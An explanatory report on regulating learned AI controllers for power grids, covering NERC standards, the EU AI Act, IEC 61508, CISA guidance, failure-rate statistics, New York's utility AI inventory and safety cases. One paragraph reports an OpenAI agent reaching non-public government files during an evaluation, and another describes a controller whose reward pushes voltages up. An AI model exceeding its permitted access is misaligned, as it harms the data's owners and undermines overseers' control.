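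In April, NERC proposed to register sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kV, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. By October the thresholds had risen to 50 MW and 100 kV, which narrowed the scope, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). The standards passed their final ballot by the middle of that month, according to *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, and the rules still need the commission's approval.

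These first standards mostly require companies to share information and coordinate their equipment. NERC (2026) told a Texas working group in August that it was leaving out technical details that were still evolving. A separate proposal on how data centres must behave during a disturbance was open for comment until 24 September, and FERC wants a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. PJM is already pursuing its own rules. After the much larger loss of load in July 2026, it began considering a requirement that data centres stay connected through brief disturbances, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*. Patel reports that PJM filed a separate proposal with FERC in November.

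It has therefore taken more than four years to get from the first events NERC analysed to a set of proposed standards. The process took longer for solar inverters, with PRC-029-1 coming into force ten years after the Blue Cut fire. Learned controllers could be easier to deal with in one respect, because a utility that installs one is already on NERC's register, whereas data centres were customers with no duties to NERC. The utility can write the equivalents in the table into its purchase contract now, before a NERC standard requires them.

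## What certification of AI systems adds and where it falls short

Grid rules bind utilities and mostly concern how the grid performs. Certification could add an examination of the AI product before anyone connects it, and duties for the company that sells it. As of December 2026, certification of learned grid controllers is mostly a future possibility. The European Union's AI law may not cover these controllers, and its duties for grid systems start only in December 2027. The international specification for AI in safety functions was still a draft in spring 2026.

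### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts most of its duties on "high-risk" ones. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, describes the Act as product safety law at heart. High-risk systems include those intended as safety components in critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. The supplier of such a system has to manage its risks throughout its life, check the training data, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight.

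In this category, suppliers assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to test the controller first. The "certificate" is the supplier's own declaration, which regulators can check later.

The Act sensibly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which excludes changes that the supplier specified and assessed in advance. A supplier could therefore describe monthly retraining in the original documents, along with the limits that every new version must meet and the tests it must pass.

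These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties applied. A supplier that follows an officially recognised ("harmonised") standard is presumed to comply with the law. Work on the standards was still under way when lawmakers approved the delay.

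The delay also creates an exemption. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the Act will not apply to high-risk systems in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030. A privately owned utility that connects a controller in November 2027 could keep it outside the Act for years by arguing that routine retraining does not significantly change its design.

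### Is a grid controller a "safety component"?

Article 3(14) of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's online guidance, defines a safety component as a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is narrower. It describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*).

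A fire alarm fits the recital because a data centre can run without one. A large grid can't run normally for long without automatic generation control, so if a utility replaced its generation control with a neural network, the recital would leave the network outside the high-risk category.

The argument for counting a learned grid controller as a safety component rests on the second half of the EU AI Act's definition. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can qualify because of the consequences of a malfunction, even if nobody intended it to serve a safety function. A learned controller that could damage transformers or cause a blackout would seem to qualify. EU courts also use recitals to interpret an article, not to override it. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* notes that the Act's definition is independent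 of those in other product laws, so those laws are little help in settling the question.

The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, lean towards the narrow reading for infrastructure. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary, the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and tools that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost are excluded. The organisation using the system must also have official status as a "critical entity", which the operator of the 1,000 batteries in the earlier example of a faulty update may lack.

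The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* point in different directions. An AI system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, although the lights are part of how a junction normally works. A system that recognises heavy vehicles on weak bridges is high-risk too, and there the Commission stresses that it is an extra safeguard which managing the bridge does not require. None of the electricity examples is a closed-loop voltage or frequency controller. The likely positions in this table are therefore partly inferences:

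| Learned system | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks dangerous commands | High-risk | It protects equipment, and the grid can run without it |
| Automatic generation control | Disputed | The grid needs it, but a malfunction could be dangerous |
| Voltage control that reduces losses | Probably outside | Its stated purpose is efficiency |
| Anomaly detection for operators | Unclear | The Commission gives examples on both sides |
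| Forecast of grid imbalance | Outside | The Commission finds no direct link to harm |

The Commission accepts that a wrong imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, but in its example a person supervises the forecasting system. A controller that acted on the forecast without human approval would be harder to exclude.

An ordinary learned controller will most likely stay outside the high-risk category if its supplier describes its purpose as balancing or efficiency. This gives suppliers an odd incentive, because adding a learned safety filter to a conventional controller would bring the high-risk duties, while a learned controller with no filter might avoid them. The question is still open. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.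 Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted one yet.

### IEC 61508 and AI

Engineers have certified safety equipment for decades under IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety. It covers electronic systems that keep machinery or a process from becoming dangerous, such as emergency shutdown systems. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 requires an average of fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level divides the permitted rate by ten.

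Hardware wears out at random, so engineers can calculate a failure rate from its parts. Software fails the same way every time it meets the same conditions, so the standard prescribes how to develop it. Developers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, review the code and test every branch. These methods reveal little about a neural network. The program that runs it may be a few dozen lines of multiplication and addition, and one test input can execute all of them. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, and no requirement corresponds to any particular weight. The 2010 edition of the standard mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against it at SIL 2 and above.

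A utility can avoid the problem by treating the learned controller as an ordinary control system and assigning the safety function to a separate system. IEC 61508 permits this if the safety system is sufficiently independent of the controller and nobody claims that the controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. Anyone who claims a lower rate must treat the controller as a safety system and meet the requirements for one.

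The standards bodies ISO and IEC have started to adapt this framework. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that an AI controls, and AI used to design safety functions. It sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can handle it, additional methods are needed, or no adequate methods exist yet. It also distinguishes AI systems that can indirectly affect a safety function, for instance by triggering it more often, from those that engineers have separated well enough to rule this out. Most learned grid controllers would count as able to affect a safety function indirectly, because any bad command may make the relays operate more often.

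TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains advice but no requirements to certify against. A new specification, TS 22440, is to supply them. According to the German standards institute DIN, the specification's first part covers the same three uses and is meant to accompany existing functional safety standards, not replace them. The examples of application are in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A manufacturer can't yet have a neural relay certified against a finished international standard.

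### Guidance from CISA and NIST

The most practical advice for utilities comes from cyber security agencies. CISA, the US cyber security agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight partner agencies from seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and covers critical infrastructure in general.

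Its failsafe advice would suit a grid controller well. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should set performance and safety thresholds below which this happens, and add the AI system's new failure modes to existing emergency procedures. The agencies also advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before an operator notices them. They say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Before adopting AI, owners should ask whether an established technology would do the job.

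The agencies leave the owner to decide how reliable the fallback should be, how quickly it should take over and how often to test it. A controller could also meet a performance threshold while using up the grid's reserves. The agencies' advice to keep refining models with new operating data conflicts with building up a long record for one version.

CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that current international AI standards are mostly written for office computing. They also consider it an open question whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial control.

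The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is also developing a version for critical infrastructure. The framework is voluntary and sets no maximum failure rate, so a utility can use it to organise its work but can't be certified as safe under it.

### How long it takes to show that failures are rare

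Suppose a utility wants to show from operating experience alone that its controller meets the SIL 1 limit of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. For 95 per cent confidence, a controller exactly at the limit should have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test:

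$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{0.00001} = 300{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

That is 34 years without a single dangerous failure. The higher levels take proportionally longer:

| Level | Maximum rate of dangerous failures | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | One per 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | One per million hours | 342 years |
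| SIL 3 | One per 10 million hours | 3,420 years |
| SIL 4 | One per 100 million hours | 34,200 years |

One failure during the test raises the time needed to demonstrate SIL 1 from 34 years to 54. Even a controller whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of running for 34 years without a failure.

Retraining makes it infeasible to prove a low failure rate from operating hours, because the count of failure-free hours restarts with each new policy. If a supplier retrains a controller every month, each version runs for about 730 hours. A month without failures shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the version fails less than once every ten days on average.

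Running the same version of a controller at 34 sites for a year would give 34 years of operation, but the sites are not 34 independent tests if they share the same weather, suppliers and network model. A flaw that shows up only in a continental heatwave might appear at every site in the same week, or at none of them that year.

The calculation also averages over all hours, although the danger comes mostly from a few of them. Suppose the grid is under severe stress for ten hours a year and the controller fails only then. It could meet a limit of one failure per 100,000 hours, or one every 11.4 years, and still fail about once in every 114 hours of severe stress. If new data centres and hotter summers raise the hours of severe stress to 50 a year, it will fail about every 2.3 years without any change to its software.

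### What can replace operating hours

Simulation can supply the 300,000 hours quickly. At five-minute intervals, they amount to 3.6 million steps. If each step takes 10 milliseconds, one processor finishes in ten hours, so the utility can repeat the whole test after every retraining. Simulation can also concentrate on storms, outages and missing data. If all the danger lies in such stressful hours, 342 independent simulated hours of stress provide as much evidence as 300,000 ordinary hours.

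The limit on this evidence is the simulator. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it hides a flaw that would cause one dangerous failure a year on the real grid. That possibility alone contributes

$$0.10 \times \frac{1}{8{,}760} \approx 0.0000114$$

expected failures per hour, which already exceeds the SIL 1 limit. More simulated hours won't reduce this figure. A second simulator from a different team might, and so would comparing the simulator's predictions with recordings of real disturbances.

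Proofs can rule out some failures, so testing only has to cover the rest. For example, if an engineer has proved that a controller's permitted range is too small to push any voltage outside its limits, the utility does not need operating hours to show that the controller won't do this.

An independent backstop can reduce the burden most. If protection stops 99 per cent of the dangerous situations that the controller creates, the controller can create one every 1,000 hours and the grid still meets the limit of one uncontrolled event per 100,000 hours. The saving shrinks quickly when some of the controller's faults also disable the protection, the common-cause problem from the discussion of relays. The table assumes that protection fails on 1 per cent of the remaining demands:

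| Backstop | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|
| None | 34 years |
| 10% of controller faults also disable it | 3.7 years |
| 1% of controller faults also disable it | 8 months |
| No shared faults | 4 months |

Four months is a realistic trial for a utility, though the utility would still have to keep one version of the policy for longer than a month. The table also covers only errors that the protection can detect, so a utility would need a separate monitor for reserves and N-1 margins.

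### What a certificate leaves out

A product certificate covers one controller, but some failures arise from interactions between controllers. The two voltage controllers that disturb each other in the earlier example would each pass a test alone, and both certificates would be accurate. The supplier can't test for this interaction because it doesn't know what the neighbouring utility will install. Finding the problem requires studying the particular grid, which in practice only the utility and its regional coordinator can do.

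The grid also keeps changing after approval, and an assessment that is reopened only when the software changes will miss this. The utility should list the grid conditions assumed in the evidence, such as the range of inertia and the lines in service, and disconnect the controller or limit it further when the grid no longer meets them.

An audit of a company's procedures can miss flaws in the controller it supplies. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can confirm that the supplier documented its training data, named someone responsible for each risk and reviewed every release. A controller whose reward leads it to raise voltages to 1.05 per unit to save energy could pass every item, because the supplier followed its procedures and the controller does what the documents say. To find the flaw, somebody has to read the reward and run the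 policy on cases where its score and the operator's interests diverge.

Certification would improve faster if regulators learned about failures, but few rules require anyone to report them. The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, within two days if there is a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A ten-hour blackout is serious, but a lawyer could argue that it wasn't irreversible because power was restored. The Act doesn't require reports of near misses, or of any failures of ordinary grid controllers if these fall outside the high-risk category. American grid rules mostly require reports based on an event's physical consequences, regardless of what software caused them.

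Even a developer may not notice a failure promptly. *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026), by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, recounts how an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government website on 18 June 2026, during an internal evaluation. OpenAI says it became aware of this on 11 August, almost eight weeks later. Ampyx Cyber points out that a utility will usually know less about a vendor's agent than its developer does. A narrow voltage controller can behave unexpectedly in far fewer ways, but its owner still needs to record its commands independently of the supplier.

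### New York's inventory of utility AI

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered 12 electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The order opens an inquiry and has no findings so far, although the headline of Walton's article calls it an audit. A department staff member called it "step zero". The need to start with a list suggests that regulators in this large state did not know everything the utilities were running.

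The list must describe each system, its objective and the level of human oversight. A second filing covers how each utility tests its systems before use and verifies them, and how people can override them. Both were due on 16 November, according to Ampyx Cyber, but the responses do not appear to be public yet.

The order avoids the AI Act's problem of definition. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards a human-defined objective. That plainly includes a learned voltage controller, whether or not anyone calls it a safety component. However, none of the uses described so far is closed-loop control of the grid. They include the inspections and outage models already mentioned, analysing drone images of vegetation, and finding spare capacity for large customers.

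The inquiry has some of the weaknesses of a process audit. The commission plans to compare the utilities' procedures with "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". This can show that a utility has an approval process, but not that a particular controller is safe. According to Ampyx Cyber's description, neither filing includes a record of past failures. The consultancy's main criticism is that an accurate list can be out of date a month later if a vendor changes its model. The commission's chair said that utilities will file reports twice a year, but the order requires only the two initial filings. Arizona opened a similar inquiry in March and scheduled a workshop for October.

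### A safety case for the whole system

The best reply to these difficulties is that a utility needs good reason to believe the grid will stay safe with the neural network connected, not a certificate for the neural network itself. A safety case is a written argument for such a claim, with evidence for each step and the conditions under which the claim holds. Nuclear and railway operators in several countries have long used safety cases.

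Take the controller from the earlier example, which may move three generators' voltage set-points by at most 0.01 per unit each while the operator keeps a particular bus at or below 1.03. The core of its safety case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| It can't raise the bus voltage by more than 0.018 per unit | Limits in the generators' own regulators, and a calculation for each outage | An outage that nobody has studied |
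| It can't cause a dangerous oscillation | A limit on how often set-points may move, and simulation of the worst pattern | A new generator or controller nearby |
| Losing it is harmless | Tests of sudden disconnection on the real grid | A software update at a power station |
| Protection works without it | Inspection of sensors, power supplies and access rights | A shared sensor or new remote access |

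None of these claims depends on the network's weights, so the argument still holds after monthly retraining as long as the supplier can't change the limits. The last column also lists what the utility should watch for after approval, which most certificates do not. The approach also fits IEC 61508, because conventional equipment still performs the safety function.

A controller confined to 0.01 per unit can't save as much energy as one with a wider range, and it may be unable to help much in an emergency. A safety argument based on such limits is also much harder to make for line switching, where a single permitted action can overload half a region. The utility would then have to show that its filter properly checks each action against both the present loading and the next outage. If the utility can't show this, the controller should only give advice.

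A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise that misses real dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for 30 years. A utility that has run a learned controller for several years without incident will be tempted to make the same assumption.

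The person who approves the safety case should not work for the supplier or for the team that wants the controller. They should look for an outage, a bad measurement or a combination of controllers that breaks one of the claims. New York's commission could ask for a safety case for any AI system that sends commands to the grid, and publish the parts that don't help an attacker. This would take more work than listing AI uses, but the public record suggests there would be very few systems to examine.
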